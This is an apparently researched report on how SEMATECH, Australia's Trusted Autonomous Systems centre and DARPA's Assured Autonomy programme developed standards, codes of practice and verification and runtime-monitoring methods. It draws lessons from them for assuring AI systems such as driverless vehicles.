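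In June 1990, SEMATECH's members agreed to guidelines on working with suppliers, which included a cost model of this kind. According to GAO, the model was meant to reduce the confusion caused by chipmakers emphasising different things in their purchasing. One supplier's executive said it would help smaller companies that could not afford to develop their own cost models.

### Which standards came from SEMATECH?

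SEMI, a trade association for equipment and materials suppliers, turned the cost model into a standard called E35. SEMATECH began work on the model in 1990, according to *Using Cost of Ownership in a Corporate Strategy* (Dance and King, 2000). It gave the model first to its members and affiliated suppliers, and later to the whole industry. In the mid-1990s it handed the software to a private company, Wright Williams & Kelly, and the development of the standard to SEMI. E35 was in SEMI's published book of standards by 1996, about six years after the work began.

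Daren Dance worked on the model at SEMATECH, then joined the software company and chaired SEMI's subcommittee on cost of ownership. He and his employer had an obvious interest in the standard's success, but Wouters and Sandholzer, who consulted 17 experts from across the industry, support the main points of this account. They report that about 3,000 companies bought the software. The standard has also outlasted the consortium, and SEMI published its latest listed revision in October 2022.

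The evidence is much weaker for E10, SEMI's standard on equipment reliability. E10 defines terms that the cost model relies on. It divides a machine's time into six states, such as productive time, standby and unscheduled downtime, and gives rules for ambiguous cases. For instance, warming up counts as productive time only if it is part of the production recipe. Assessing a network that reads road signs would require similar rules, perhaps to decide whether misreading a sign for a tenth of a second counts as an error.

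E10 cannot have originated in SEMATECH's handover in the mid-1990s, although Wouters and Sandholzer attribute both standards to it. *SEMI E10-96* (Trio, 1997) explains that E10 already existed as a guideline in 1992. Trio, a SEMI engineer, credits a SEMI subcommittee with turning the guideline into a full standard in 1996 and doesn't mention SEMATECH. SEMATECH probably influenced E10 indirectly, because the subcommittee wrote some of the new definitions to agree with E35.

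SEMATECH contributed to at least two later standards. International SEMATECH led the effort to complete a SEMI standard for collecting data from equipment, which took volunteers more than 1,700 hours, according to the trade magazine Semiconductor Digest. SEMI's guide to equipment training, E150, drew on the work of a council that SEMATECH and its affiliated suppliers created in 1992. Solid Performance Solutions, a training company, says the drafters finished the guide quickly in 2007 because so much of the work already existed. That work might not have survived for fifteen years without a standing body such as SEMI.

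E35 is a voluntary guide to a calculation and sets no limit on what a machine may cost. An equivalent for AI would give everyone a method for counting misread signs, and a regulator would decide how many are too many.

The standard also let companies cooperate without revealing their most sensitive figures. "Yield is the big secret," one expert told Wouters and Sandholzer. Companies helped build public calculations for new technologies, using common definitions and rough estimates, and then privately entered their own figures. SEMI published example values for wages, rents and similar costs so that a chipmaker and a supplier could discuss a machine without disclosing their real costs.

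AI companies could use a shared method in the same way, but keeping their figures secret would do more harm. A chipmaker that buys a machine soon learns what it costs to run and can compare that with the supplier's promise, whereas a pedestrian cannot check how often a car misreads signs. If the carmaker puts secret figures into a public formula, an assessor therefore has to see the figures as well as the formula.

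### The industry roadmap

SEMATECH's other major contribution was a shared timetable. A new generation of chips needs many new machines and materials at once, and a supplier that is ready too early has nobody to sell to. Companies therefore agreed on a roadmap of what the next generations would require, when each part had to be ready, and which unsolved problems could hold up the rest. Flamm traces the roadmap to a workshop that a federal advisory body held in 1992. SEMATECH then provided technical leadership for the national roadmaps of 1994 and 1997, after which the roadmap became international.

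New generations of chip technology had been arriving about every three years, and SEMATECH wanted to shorten this to two. The next generation came a year earlier than the 1994 roadmap predicted, and the 1997 edition adopted the two-year pace. Flamm estimates that cheaper manufacturing caused about half of the fall in quality-adjusted microprocessor prices in the late 1990s. The faster pace accounted for perhaps a sixth to a third of that half, or about 8% to 17% of the total fall. Competition had also intensified around the world, so not all of this effect can be attributed to the roadmap. Flamm helped devise the government's policy of opening SEMATECH to foreign companies, so he is not a detached observer.

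The faster pace was hard to reverse. Some in the industry repeatedly called for a return to a three-year cycle to improve profits, but no company wanted to risk slowing down alone.

A roadmap for AI assurance could list the methods that regulators will need and the problems that must be solved first, such as detecting unfamiliar images. It would be harder to follow than a roadmap for chips, because chipmakers could measure their progress by the width of the lines on a chip, and nobody has a comparable measure of how well an assurance method works.

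### GAO's eight lessons

GAO drew eight lessons from SEMATECH's first five years. It was advising Congress on consortia meant to make American manufacturers more competitive, and some of the lessons suit an assurance centre better than others.

| GAO's lesson | Does it suit an assurance centre? |
|---|---|
| Companies should lead the consortium and pay at least half | Doubtful if the centre judges their own products |
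| Study the whole industry first, including suppliers, and write a realistic plan | Yes, and include regulators, assessors and insurers |
| Senior executives should set priorities and follow progress | In part: they can release staff and data, but should not influence findings |
| Improve relations between manufacturers and their suppliers | Yes, where a manufacturer buys AI components and needs evidence about them |
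| Choose projects that are useful across the industry | Yes; this is the main reason to share the work |
| Consider giving smaller companies some access | Yes, since a method needs many users to become a common one |
| Do not assume that better technology will create jobs | The equivalent is not to assume that better tests will make products safer |
| Decide in advance how public funding will end | Yes, but with different criteria |

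GAO argued that companies should lead because they best understood their manufacturing weaknesses and had their own money at stake. This argument is convincing when the goal is to compete with Japan. If the members choose the wrong projects, they lose money and market share, so they have a strong reason to correct the mistake, as SEMATECH did in 1989.

The members also had good reason to want demanding tests, because they bought the machines and would lose production if the machines were unreliable. Companies that buy AI systems are in a similar position, and a group of hospitals could sensibly lead a centre that tests diagnostic software from outside suppliers. A group of software developers testing their own products would have less reason to be strict, since much of the harm from a weak test would fall on patients. The developers would still know more than anyone about how their systems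 fail, and a centre should use that knowledge without necessarily letting them choose the tests.

GAO's advice to start with a realistic plan applies easily to an AI assurance centre. SEMATECH spent its first years on a factory before it had studied the suppliers its members depended on. An assurance centre could make the same mistake by developing a test that no approval authority has the data or staff to use. SEMATECH's officials replied that a consortium also needs freedom to change direction. GAO agreed, but stood by its advice.

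Congress had never decided when SEMATECH's subsidy should end. DARPA proposed to replace it with funding for individual projects, but SEMATECH's officials feared that this would favour research that was ten years from use over work that companies could apply in two or three. GAO listed other options, such as continuing the subsidy until American manufacturers had caught up with Japan, or reducing the government's share each year. SEMATECH's officials suggested that funding continue until one of the largest members left because it no longer gained enough from membership.

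That last test would work badly for assurance, because a company might leave after the centre found a fault in its product, and the centre would then lose its government money for doing its job. The government would do better to stop funding work on a method once another body has taken responsibility for it, as SEMI did with the cost model.

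## What did Australia's Trusted Autonomous Systems centre produce?

Australia's Trusted Autonomous Systems centre spent most of its money on military robots, but it also developed tools for showing that uncrewed vehicles are safe. In April 2022 it published the most substantial of these, a code of practice for uncrewed boats. Developers can use the code when they apply to the Australian Maritime Safety Authority (AMSA), the civil regulator, for permission to operate. AMSA does not mention the code in its published guidance for small uncrewed boats.

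### A civil research scheme adapted for defence

In a 2012 evaluation for the government, the Allen Consulting Group estimated that the economic benefits of Australia's civil cooperative research centres were about three times their costs. Estimates like this count benefits that economists can price, such as extra sales, so they are a poor guide to a safety method's value. Some civil centres also work on rules. Blue Economy CRC's *Code of Practice for Aquaculture Vessels* (2022) describes a project to write a code for offshore fish-farming vessels, because the requirements were spread across several sets of rules.

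The defence ministry announced the first centre of its own in December 2017. The founding members were the ministry, RMIT University and two defence companies (BAE Systems Australia and DefendTex), according to the Australian Department of Defence's *First Defence Cooperative Research Centre Formed* (2017). The centre's chair, Jim McDowell, drew up the plan with a panel of experts from industry, universities and the Australian and British defence ministries, according to Australian Defence Magazine's *First Defence CRC for Trusted Autonomous Systems formed*.

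The ministry gave the centre its A$50 million without an open competition. The grant ran from March 2018 to June 2024, about nine months short of the seven years the minister had announced, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *Grant Award View* (2020). Contributions from industry could have brought the centre's total value to more than A$121 million (iTnews' *Defence gets its autonomous systems CRC*).

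### Who paid for the assurance work?

The centre ran 23 projects and two "common good" activities, its chief executive, Glen Schafer, told Defence Connect. One activity covered ethics and law, and the other, Assurance of Autonomy, covered regulation, certification and test ranges. The federal A$50 million paid for six of the projects and one of the activities. That activity must have been ethics and law, because Trusted Autonomous Systems says the Queensland government funded the assurance activity, including the code of practice.

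The published figures allow only a rough estimate of how the money was divided. The main ethics and law project, at two universities, cost A$9 million over five years, according to the University of Queensland's *Ethics meet machines in Australian-first* (2019). If all of that came from the federal grant, it was 18% of the grant. The centre put Queensland's investment at A$15 million in its *Submission to Independent Review of Domestic Commercial Vessel Safety Legislation* (2022).

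Ethics, law and assurance would have received A$24 million of the A$65 million in public money, or about 37%, if Queensland had spent its whole A$15 million on assurance. The real share was probably much lower, because Queensland also helped to fund a vision system for drones and, through the centre, supported a speech-technology project described in the University of Queensland's *AI and automation in language technologies* (2022).

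Most of the other projects built systems. BAE Systems worked on software to let several uncrewed ground vehicles operate together, and Thales worked on swarms of underwater vehicles to clear mines. Schafer said the drone vision system, Athena AI, had won several million dollars in further investment and military orders, and that Lockheed Martin was using another company's radio-spectrum software in a large air defence project. He was promoting the centre, but orders and contracts are fairly solid evidence that customers wanted the results.

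The division of funding makes economic sense, because a company can sell a better mine-clearing system but can't make money from a free guide to boat regulations. Queensland paid for the guide, partly to attract business to the state's test ranges.

### Boat rules that assume a crew

Under Australian law, a commercial boat normally needs a certificate of survey, which covers its design and construction, and a certificate of operation. Its crew need certificates of competency. The law defines crew as people on board, so a boat with nobody on board cannot meet the ordinary requirements. Trusted Autonomous Systems explained that every owner of an autonomous boat therefore had to ask the Australian Maritime Safety Authority (AMSA) for an exemption, even for research equipment a metre long, because the law defines "vessel" broadly.

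AMSA and the owner had to negotiate suitable requirements for each exemption without an approved standard to start from, and some developers replaced their boat with a new version every six months. The surveyors who inspect boats for AMSA generally lacked the skills to check software. Software that kept learning after approval could also become quite different from what AMSA had approved.

Rachel Horne led the centre's assurance work. In *Regulating Trusted Autonomous Systems in Australia* (2023), Horne, Putland and Brady argued that Australia's safety regulators were willing to work with industry but had limited resources, so third parties from industry, government and universities could develop and test new assurance frameworks and help regulators become more flexible. AMSA had already accepted part of this argument in its policy on uncrewed vessels (AMSA, 2020), where it said that it drew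 on third parties' expertise to find suitable regulatory solutions.

The centre was well placed to help because some of its staff had experience of maritime regulation. Horne had worked on reforming the boat law in 2020, and a colleague, Clare East, had been a manager of maritime regulation at AMSA, according to the notes to a podcast, *Regulation of novel technology*. The argument for third parties also suited the centre's own plans, since in 2022 it proposed a business unit to provide regulatory support to commercial and defence clients.

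### The code and the tools around it

The centre's team began by reviewing similar codes, including a British one (Spatial Source's *Code of practice for autonomous vehicles*). Its own code covers the design, construction, survey and operation of boats less than 12 metres long that travel at up to 10 knots, the same limits as in AMSA's guidance. Separate guidance materials explain how to apply the code and follow AMSA's procedures.

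The centre also worked on how uncrewed boats can comply with the international rules for preventing collisions at sea, known as COLREGs. These rules, such as the requirement to keep a proper lookout, assume that people on board can see what is happening and decide what to do. The centre and Frazer-Nash, an engineering consultancy, developed a framework for identifying which rules apply to a particular boat and operation, what the boat must be able to do to comply, and how its operator can show that it does. The developers consulted AMSA and boat operators, then tried the framework in a live demonstration, as YachtHub's *Uncrewed Boats Put To Test In Australian First* reported.

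The collision framework is probably the closest thing to an assurance method that the centre published. Much like an assurance case, it links a legal duty to a capability and the capability to evidence. An engineer still has to decide how much evidence is enough, for instance how often the boat's cameras may fail to detect a kayak.

The RAS-Gateway website made this material easier to find. Advance Queensland, the state's innovation programme, describes three tools on the site: a digital version of the collision framework, a tool for assessing the air and ground risks of drone flights, and a "pathway finder" that helps users identify the requirements for their boat. The site also has information on two Queensland test ranges. These resources could save a small company a lot of time, but most of the material explains existing rules rather than offering new ways to test software.

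The centre produced a responsible AI toolkit that helps defence developers identify and manage legal, regulatory and ethical issues. The ministry had not formally adopted an AI strategy when *Australia's Approach to AI Governance in Security and Defence* (2021) appeared, which left room for such a toolkit. Schafer described it as part of the centre's legacy, but didn't name any purchase or approval that depended on it.

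The centre also did some work on aircraft. Revolution Aerospace, a Queensland company, led a project to write a standard for designing and testing "detect and avoid" systems, which keep drones away from other aircraft. The standard was for low-risk airspace away from airports, according to Unmanned Airspace's *Queensland, Australia, launches new detect and avoid research project*.

### One boat's route through the code

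Gibbs & Cox Australia, a ship design company, used the code in 2023 for a new boat called EMAPS. The boat is 5.85 metres long and draws power from its environment. Software steers it, while an operator on shore watches through cameras and can take control at any moment. Three of the company's employees, Stotz, Catton and Cameron (2024), described the process in *A Case Study in the Application of Trusted Autonomous Systems*.

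They first had to find out whether the boat needed a certificate of survey or could apply for an exemption. EMAPS normally travels at 6 knots but can reach 17, which is above the 10-knot limit, so the code and AMSA's guidance both seemed to require a certificate. But when the company discussed the boat with AMSA, they concluded that it should apply for an exemption. This decision affected the rest of the process more than any other, and talking to the regulator was more useful in making it than either document.

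The company then followed the code's steps:

1. It wrote a concept of operations, which explains what the boat will do and who will control it.
2. It assessed the risks in the boat's design.
3. It set up a safety management system, with operating procedures and an emergency plan.
4. It worked out how many people it needed to launch, control and recover the boat, and what skills they needed.
5. It checked the boat against the collision rules, using a template from the centre.
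6. It went through the remaining chapters of the code that applied to the boat.

The engineers found the centre's documents "invaluable". The most useful parts were worked examples for two other small boats, about 5 and 6 metres long, which reassured them that they had checked the right things and that their solutions were suitable. Their main complaint was that the centre hadn't covered AMSA's list of ready-made alternatives to its ordinary requirements, though several of those alternatives were relevant to uncrewed boats.

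AMSA expects a failure mode and effects analysis, in which engineers list the ways each system could fail and what would happen next. The EMAPS team identified more risks by writing the operating procedures and emergency plan than through this analysis, which was mainly useful for finding what they had missed. This is one team's experience with one boat, but a centre could test it properly by asking several teams to assess the same boat by both methods.

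The company hired accredited surveyors early to check the plans before construction began. It planned to start with a 14-day permit for sea trials, then apply for temporary exemptions of 90 days each during prototype testing, and then seek a longer-term exemption. When Stotz and colleagues wrote their paper, they had drafted the exemption applications but not submitted them. The case therefore shows that a developer found the code helpful in preparing an application, but not that AMSA accepted the result. East, who also worked for the centre, gave the engineers feedback on the paper.

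In their recommendations after working through the code, they still asked for a process for certifying the software that steers a boat and the control station on shore. They also wanted standards for what the software should do, how to assure it and how to protect it from cyberattacks. The code had helped them organise the application and think about the whole boat, but it apparently hadn't given them an accepted way to show that the software would recognise another boat and keep clear of it, which is the hardest part of the problem and the part that matters most for AI assurance.

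### Has the regulator adopted the code?

AMSA's own guidance for exemption applications covers a boat's flotation, stability, fuel pipes, electrics, steering and manuals. It cites published standards for details such as fuel hoses and propeller shafts, but not the centre's code. For navigation, AMSA expects the person in control to have "sufficient information to identify navigational hazards" and to be able to comply with the collision rules. The centre's framework would help a developer show this, but the guidance doesn't mention it.

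The code is also missing from *Autonomous vessels in Australia*, a general page that AMSA last updated four months after the code came out. AMSA wrote there that exemptions could be appropriate in the early stages and that it was working on a more sustainable approach.

The centre saw a risk that AMSA would write its own code. In 2022 an independent panel reviewing the boat law suggested that lower-risk boats could rely mainly on general safety duties, supplemented by codes of practice that AMSA would develop with industry. In its *Submission in response to the Independent Review of Domestic Commercial Vessel Safety* (2022), the centre supported the idea but objected to AMSA's having to "start from scratch" when a code for autonomous boats already existed. It asked AMSA to clarify the legal effect of such codes and stressed that following a code should be only one of the ways to comply.

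Horne, Grimley and colleagues wrote in *Analysis of the current regulatory landscape for autonomous and remotely operated vessels* (2024) that the code was still a voluntary standard two years after its publication. They added that Australia's regulations contained no technical standards tailored to these boats, and that all such boats operating under the civil law had relied on exemptions. Horne had led the centre's assurance work, so she would almost certainly have known if AMSA had adopted its code. Stotz and colleagues recommended that AMSA include the centre's guidance in its own documents, which also suggests it had not yet done so.

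AMSA may still use the code informally, since applicants can cite it and officials can find it persuasive. Trusted Autonomous Systems seems not to have known how common this was. In a later survey, it asked users whether the code had helped them obtain a certificate, exemption or other approval, and what would make them more likely to use it.

AMSA did act on another of the centre's proposals, for a regulatory sandbox, where developers can test new technology under relaxed rules. In 2023 it approved one at ReefWorks, the Australian Institute of Marine Science's test range near Townsville. For five years, developers can test uncrewed boats up to 12 metres long there, at up to 20 knots, without applying for a permit (Marine Technology News' *Australia Creates Permit-Free, Autonomous Marine Tech Test Area* (2023)). The centre had campaigned for the sandbox with the institute and another organisation,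 and had already used the range in September 2022 to try out the code with several boats.

The sandbox was probably easier for AMSA to accept than the code. It covers a limited area for a limited time, and the institute runs the range, whereas adopting the code would have affected applications nationwide. The sandbox should also produce useful evidence, because ReefWorks plans to share what it learns with regulators. But a developer that wants to operate outside the test range still has to satisfy the ordinary rules or get an exemption.

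### After the funding ended

The defence ministry's grant and the ethics and law programme both ended in June 2024. The centre's company continued in a different line of business. *Trusted Autonomous Systems Limited*, an undated listing from the defence industry network AIDN, presents the company as a supplier of technology that lets one person command many robots. That makes it an awkward choice to maintain a safety code that its customers and competitors may use.

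The code also needs maintenance because international collision rules may change, AMSA may rewrite its guidance, and developers like Gibbs & Cox will find omissions. The centre had published the code and collision framework on its own website, so even access to them depended on the company keeping the site running. Another Australian centre, SmartSat CRC, planned more explicitly for its end. Its *Preparing for the next chapter* (2025) announced, eight months before its federal funding was due to end, that a new space institute would take over its activities and assets.

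Some of the centre's expertise moved into government with its staff. By 2024 Horne was a director in the office of Defence's seaworthiness regulator, which oversees the safety of military vessels. Defence regulates these vessels more flexibly than AMSA regulates civil ones. The official responsible for a vessel proposes the standards it will meet and prepares a "seaworthiness case", which must include an argument that the risks to people and the environment are as low as reasonably practicable. Horne and colleagues reported that the office had issued guidance on making this case for uncrewed vessels and was planning a separate register for them. They mentioned the centre's code as one standard that developers could use.

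Defence also published new design rules for uncrewed naval vessels in May 2024. The Australian Naval Classification Authority (2024) requires operators to rate each vessel from 0 to 4 on how well people can monitor it remotely, how much they can control it remotely, and how much it can do by itself. For example, a vessel at autonomy level 2 avoids collisions by itself but relies on a person to respond to its requests for help, while one at level 4 does not rely on help at all. These ratings help determine which performance requirements apply to the vessel.

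The authority's general requirements do not cite the centre's code. But the documents that will list acceptable technical standards and codes of practice were still in development, according to the Australian Department of Defence's web page *Division 5*, last updated in June 2024. If Defence includes the centre's code in those documents, following it would become a recognised way to meet the naval rules, a stronger status than AMSA has given it.

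## What did DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme produce?

The engineers who used the Australian code still had no accepted way to show that a boat's software would recognise another boat. DARPA had been funding research on this kind of problem since 2018. Its Assured Autonomy programme produced methods for checking aircraft, ground vehicles and undersea vehicles that contain machine-learning components, and researchers outside the programme have adopted one of its test problems. There is much less evidence that manufacturers or regulators rely on the methods.

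### What DARPA wanted

DARPA (2017) announced the programme in August 2017. One popular way to assure a driverless car was to compare its accident rate with that of human drivers. At a briefing for potential contractors, DARPA quoted an estimate from RAND, a research organisation, that this comparison would take 11 billion miles of driving over 500 years and cost $6 billion, because serious accidents are rare. Simulation reduces the driving needed, but DARPA thought it gave very little confidence about rare disasters.

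Sandeep Neema, the programme manager, wanted engineers to state a vehicle's safety goals and collect evidence for each one. Much of it would be "conditional evidence", which counts only while certain conditions hold. For example, a test in dry daylight supports only claims about operating in dry daylight. DARPA spoke of continual assurance because the vehicle therefore needs a runtime monitor, which is software that watches the system in operation and triggers a safe response when one of those conditions fails.

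DARPA planned one phase of 18 months and two of 15, ending in 2022. It budgeted $15.7 million for 2018 and $17.5 million for 2019, and asked for $25.6 million for 2020, according to DARPA's *Information & Communications Technology* (2019). It also gave bidders some illustrative targets:

| | Before the programme | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantities that describe the system (position, speed and so on) | 10 or more, without learning | 20 | 40 | 100 |
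| Learning-enabled components | None | 1–2 simple ones | 2–4 of medium complexity | 4–6 complex ones |
| Computing overhead of the monitors | Not applicable | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Pieces of conditional evidence in the assurance case | Not applicable | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Physical trials needed | 10,000–100,000 | A tenth as many | A hundredth | A thousandth |

Meeting the last target would leave engineers with 10 to 100 physical trials. When DARPA described the first phase in *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020), it listed successful demonstrations but gave no scores against these targets.

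### Who was in charge?

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* describes the agency as a flat organisation whose programme managers serve limited terms and have a lot of freedom to take risks. DARPA had far more control over Assured Autonomy than over SEMATECH.

DARPA separated the companies that supplied vehicles from the teams that developed assurance methods. A supplier could not win a contract to develop the methods, even as a subcontractor. Boeing provided an aircraft problem, and teams from Collins Aerospace, the NASA contractor SGT and the University of California, Berkeley worked on it. HRL Laboratories worked with an Army research centre on a small military truck, and Vanderbilt University and the University of Pennsylvania worked with Northrop Grumman on an undersea vehicle.

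DARPA also asked the method teams to plan for more than one vehicle, so that their methods would not be limited to Boeing's aircraft. Suppliers had to use unclassified vehicles, provide simulators or design models, and write test problems that other contractors could use without restriction. A consortium could adopt the same rules if its members voted for them.

Because DARPA paid, no company could save money by staying out and waiting for the results. The companies also had little to fear from the research. Boeing contributed an experimental system, so a fault in it would not lead to a recall. But nobody had promised to use the results. SEMATECH's members had paid for their cost model and bought the machines it compared, whereas DARPA still had to find users for its methods after the research ended.

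### Keeping an aircraft on the centreline

The best-documented test problem was to keep an aircraft on the centreline while it taxied. In Boeing's experimental system, a camera on the right wing takes a picture, and a neural network, TaxiNet, estimates two things from it. One is the aircraft's distance from the centreline in metres, and the other is the angle between the aircraft's heading and the line. A simple controller then steers. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) used this rule:

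steering angle = −0.74p − 0.44θ

Here p is the estimated distance in metres and θ (theta) is the estimated heading error in degrees. If the aircraft is 5 metres to one side and points 10 degrees away from the line, the controller steers back by about 8 degrees. If the network wrongly estimates the distance as 1 metre, the controller steers back by about 5 degrees, and the aircraft returns to the line more slowly than it should.

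The controller and the aircraft's motion are easy to describe mathematically. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) explains that the camera and the network are harder to describe, because light, weather and flaws in the camera produce far more variety than any set of training images contains.

Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) describes how the Berkeley team used its VerifAI toolkit to test this requirement in a flight simulator. In many runs the aircraft started up to 8 metres off the line. It then had ten seconds to come within 1.5 metres and had to stay there until the simulation ended.

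Boeing gave Berkeley the network without describing the training images, and the Berkeley team drew its first conclusions before learning how Boeing had trained it. The team then trained its own version and repeated the experiments. An outside assessor would do well to copy this procedure, since testers who know the training data may look for failures only where they expect them.

### Proving that the network is safe

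Testing in a simulator can find failures but doesn't show that none are left. Formal verification aims to do that by proving mathematically that a system meets a requirement in every case its model covers. For the taxiing problem, the 2021 study aimed to prove that the aircraft would not leave the runway and that the controller would guide it towards the centre.

Nobody can list every possible picture of a runway, so the researchers trained a second network to generate pictures. The generator takes four numbers: the aircraft's distance from the line, its heading error, and two numbers that stand for everything else that varies between pictures. The researchers joined the generator to the taxiing network to form one network with only four inputs, and a verification tool can analyse whole ranges of those inputs at once. The proof covers only pictures that the generator can produce, so it doesn't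 cover puddles if the generator never learned to produce them.

This worked only after drastic simplification. According to *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024), the researchers shrank the original colour images from 200 by 360 pixels to 8 by 16 in greyscale, which cut each image from 216,000 numbers to 128. They also replaced their first generator with a smaller one that imitated it, because the verification tool could analyse the smaller one more easily.

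Researchers shrank the taxiing network too, partly to make it easier to analyse with Marabou, a verification tool. *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020) used a network with 32 "ReLU" units, each of which passes on a positive signal and blocks a negative one. Each unit can be on or off, so 32 units allow up to about 4.3 billion combinations, and every extra unit doubles that number. Verification tools can rule out many combinations without checking them one by one, but the work still tends to grow very quickly as units are added.

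The network that industrial partners supplied for *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) had about 100 layers and more than two million adjustable parameters. A proof about a network with 32 units provides almost no information about this larger one. The proof could still be useful if a manufacturer were willing to put the small network in the aircraft, and a small network may also be harder to fool by changing a few pixels. But the manufacturer would give up image detail to make the proof possible.

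Later researchers tried less demanding approaches to the same problem. *VeriX* (2022) identifies the pixels an estimate depends on, meaning that modest changes to the other pixels cannot shift the estimate by more than a set amount. The network mostly relied on the centreline, as it should.

*SAVER* (2024) uses random samples to draw a conclusion about probability. The simulated aircraft started 5 metres off the centreline with a heading error of 10 degrees, and the researchers added random noise to every pixel of the reduced image. They could not show that the aircraft had at least a 90% chance of being within 1 metre of the centreline after 100 metres of taxiing. The network did poorly, but the method was useful because it turned a vague worry about noisy cameras into a requirement that the system failed.

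### Contracts between components

Engineers can also avoid analysing the network directly, at least at first. They can write a contract for each component, which is a guarantee about its behaviour that holds as long as the other components meet their own contracts. For example, the controller's contract might be that it will keep the aircraft within 1.5 metres of the line as long as the distance estimate is never wrong by more than half a metre. Engineers can prove this with conventional methods, because it concerns only the controller and the motion of the aircraft. They then need to find out only how often the network's estimate is wrong by more than half a metre.

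The half metre in this example is invented, and choosing the right figure is part of the problem. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) presents a way to derive such assumptions automatically. Its model divides the aircraft's possible positions and headings into a few categories and marks some of them as errors, such as being off the taxiway. Software then analyses how the controller and aircraft can reach an error and computes what the network must do to prevent it. A series of wrong estimates can steer the aircraft off the taxiway even if each one is within a plausible range, so keeping each estimate within that range is not enough.

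*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* uses statistical methods to calculate the probability that the aircraft eventually reaches an error state. Assessors often want to know this probability, but its accuracy depends on how well the researchers have measured the network's mistakes.

Contracts are probably the programme's most useful idea for a standard. A regulator could specify the guarantee a perception system must meet and let manufacturers choose how to build and test the system.

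### Monitoring the network in operation

If nobody can prove that the network will always do what it is supposed to, the aircraft needs a safeguard for when it fails. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) describes a monitor that checks for unsafe or unexpected behaviour and switches to a simpler alternative that engineers have already shown to be safe. The network may still make mistakes, but they should not endanger the aircraft as long as the monitor detects them in time and the alternative is safe wherever the aircraft is. For example, stopping would be dangerous on a runway where another aircraft is about to land, even if it is safe on an empty taxiway.

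According to the Assured Autonomy Tools Portal, a website for the programme's results, Collins tried this on Boeing's platform with a simulated defect in the network, and the monitor intervened to keep the system safe. The programme's teams also tested their software on a small live aircraft. The software detected an obstacle and steered around it. When someone obscured the camera or added noise to its images, the software stopped the aircraft until it could safely continue.

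An invented calculation shows how much a monitor can help. Suppose the network breaks its error bound in one of every 1,000 test conditions, and the monitor catches 95% of those errors. The share that goes undetected is

1/1,000 × 5/100 = 1/20,000

To show this directly, with 95% confidence, testers would need about 60,000 randomly chosen conditions in a row without an undetected error. Measuring the network and the monitor separately takes far fewer tests, but 10,000 conditions would produce only about ten errors, too few to estimate the monitor's success rate reliably. Engineers therefore plant defects, as Collins did, and count how many the monitor catches, although planted defects may be easier to notice than natural ones.

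The figure of one in 20,000 also assumes that the test conditions match real ones. If low winter sun made the network fail in one of every 100 conditions, and the monitor caught only 80% of those errors, errors would go undetected in one of every 500 conditions, 40 times the original rate. The figure excludes false alarms. A monitor that stopped the aircraft needlessly in one of every 100 conditions would do so about ten times for every real error, and the crew might well switch it off.

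### Recognising unfamiliar images

A monitor for the winter sun has to detect when the camera's images no longer resemble the training images. In *Assurance-based Learning-enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, Karsai, Koutsoukos and colleagues describe how the Vanderbilt team did this with a variational autoencoder, a neural network trained to compress an image and then reconstruct it. The network reconstructs familiar images well and unfamiliar ones badly, so the difference between the original and the reconstruction measures how unfamiliar an image is.

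The detector works in four steps:

1. It makes N slightly different reconstructions of each new image and measures the error of each.
2. It compares each error with the errors for a reserve of ordinary images. The p-value is the share of ordinary images whose error is at least as large, so a small p-value means a strange image.
3. It combines the p-values p₁ to p_N into one score, M, which becomes very large if many of them are small:

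   M = ∫₀¹ (εp₁^(ε−1)) × … × (εp_N^(ε−1)) dε

4. It keeps a running total by adding each score and subtracting a fixed allowance, without letting the total fall below zero. When the total passes a threshold, it raises an alarm.

M is about 0.4 when three reconstructions each have a p-value of 0.5, and about 165 when each has a p-value of 0.01. The allowance and threshold keep a single odd picture from causing an alarm, although a higher threshold also delays the response to a real problem.

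The Vanderbilt researchers tested the method on emergency braking in a driving simulator. They trained the network that estimates distance on 8,160 images with a rain setting between 0 and 20 on a scale up to 100. A car travelling at 90 to 100 km/h approached an obstacle about 100 metres away and was supposed to stop 1 to 3 metres short of it. The detector responded quickly when the researchers moved conditions outside the training range, and it raised few false alarms.

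The system took a new picture every twentieth of a second. A car at 100 km/h travels 1.4 metres in that time, so a delay of ten pictures uses up 14 metres of road. The simulated rain changed only the camera images. Real rain also makes the road slippery, so the test shows that the detector can recognise bad weather but not that the car could then stop in time.

The detector took about as long to run as the network it was checking. DARPA wanted monitors to use less than 10% of the vehicle's normal computing resources. Running time and computing resources are different measures, but a detector this slow could easily exceed that limit on a small vehicle. Koutsoukos reports in *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* that the same team also tried its detectors on airport images and an undersea vehicle.

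### An assurance case that changes

An ordinary assurance case is a document that can become outdated when conditions change. DARPA wanted an assurance case that software could re-evaluate while the vehicle was moving. For example, if the case assumes dry weather and a monitor detects rain, the software should lower its confidence in every claim that depends on that assumption.

Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2023), in *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components*, worked on the numbers needed for an assurance case. They used Gaussian process regression, a statistical technique that gives both an estimate and a range of uncertainty, which typically widens in conditions unlike those in the data. A regulator could use the result when deciding whether to approve a taxiing system, and the aircraft could use it to switch to another system when confidence falls too low.

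The approach is attractive to regulators, who otherwise have to approve a system once and hope that conditions don't change. It is less clear who would be responsible for the updates. Someone must agree beforehand how low the software's confidence in the safety case may fall before the aircraft stops. Statistical methods can't set that threshold, because it depends on how much risk people are willing to accept.

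### Results on land and under the sea

HRL's tools searched for situations where a neural network would behave unsafely, and the team used a simulator to confirm that these situations were unsafe. On the military truck, HRL also demonstrated a network that sorted laser measurements into ground and obstacles. Some of the network's mathematical properties had computer-checked proofs, and a monitor measured how far the truck departed from the mathematical model. DARPA reported a significant improvement over a baseline system but didn't publish the size of the improvement.

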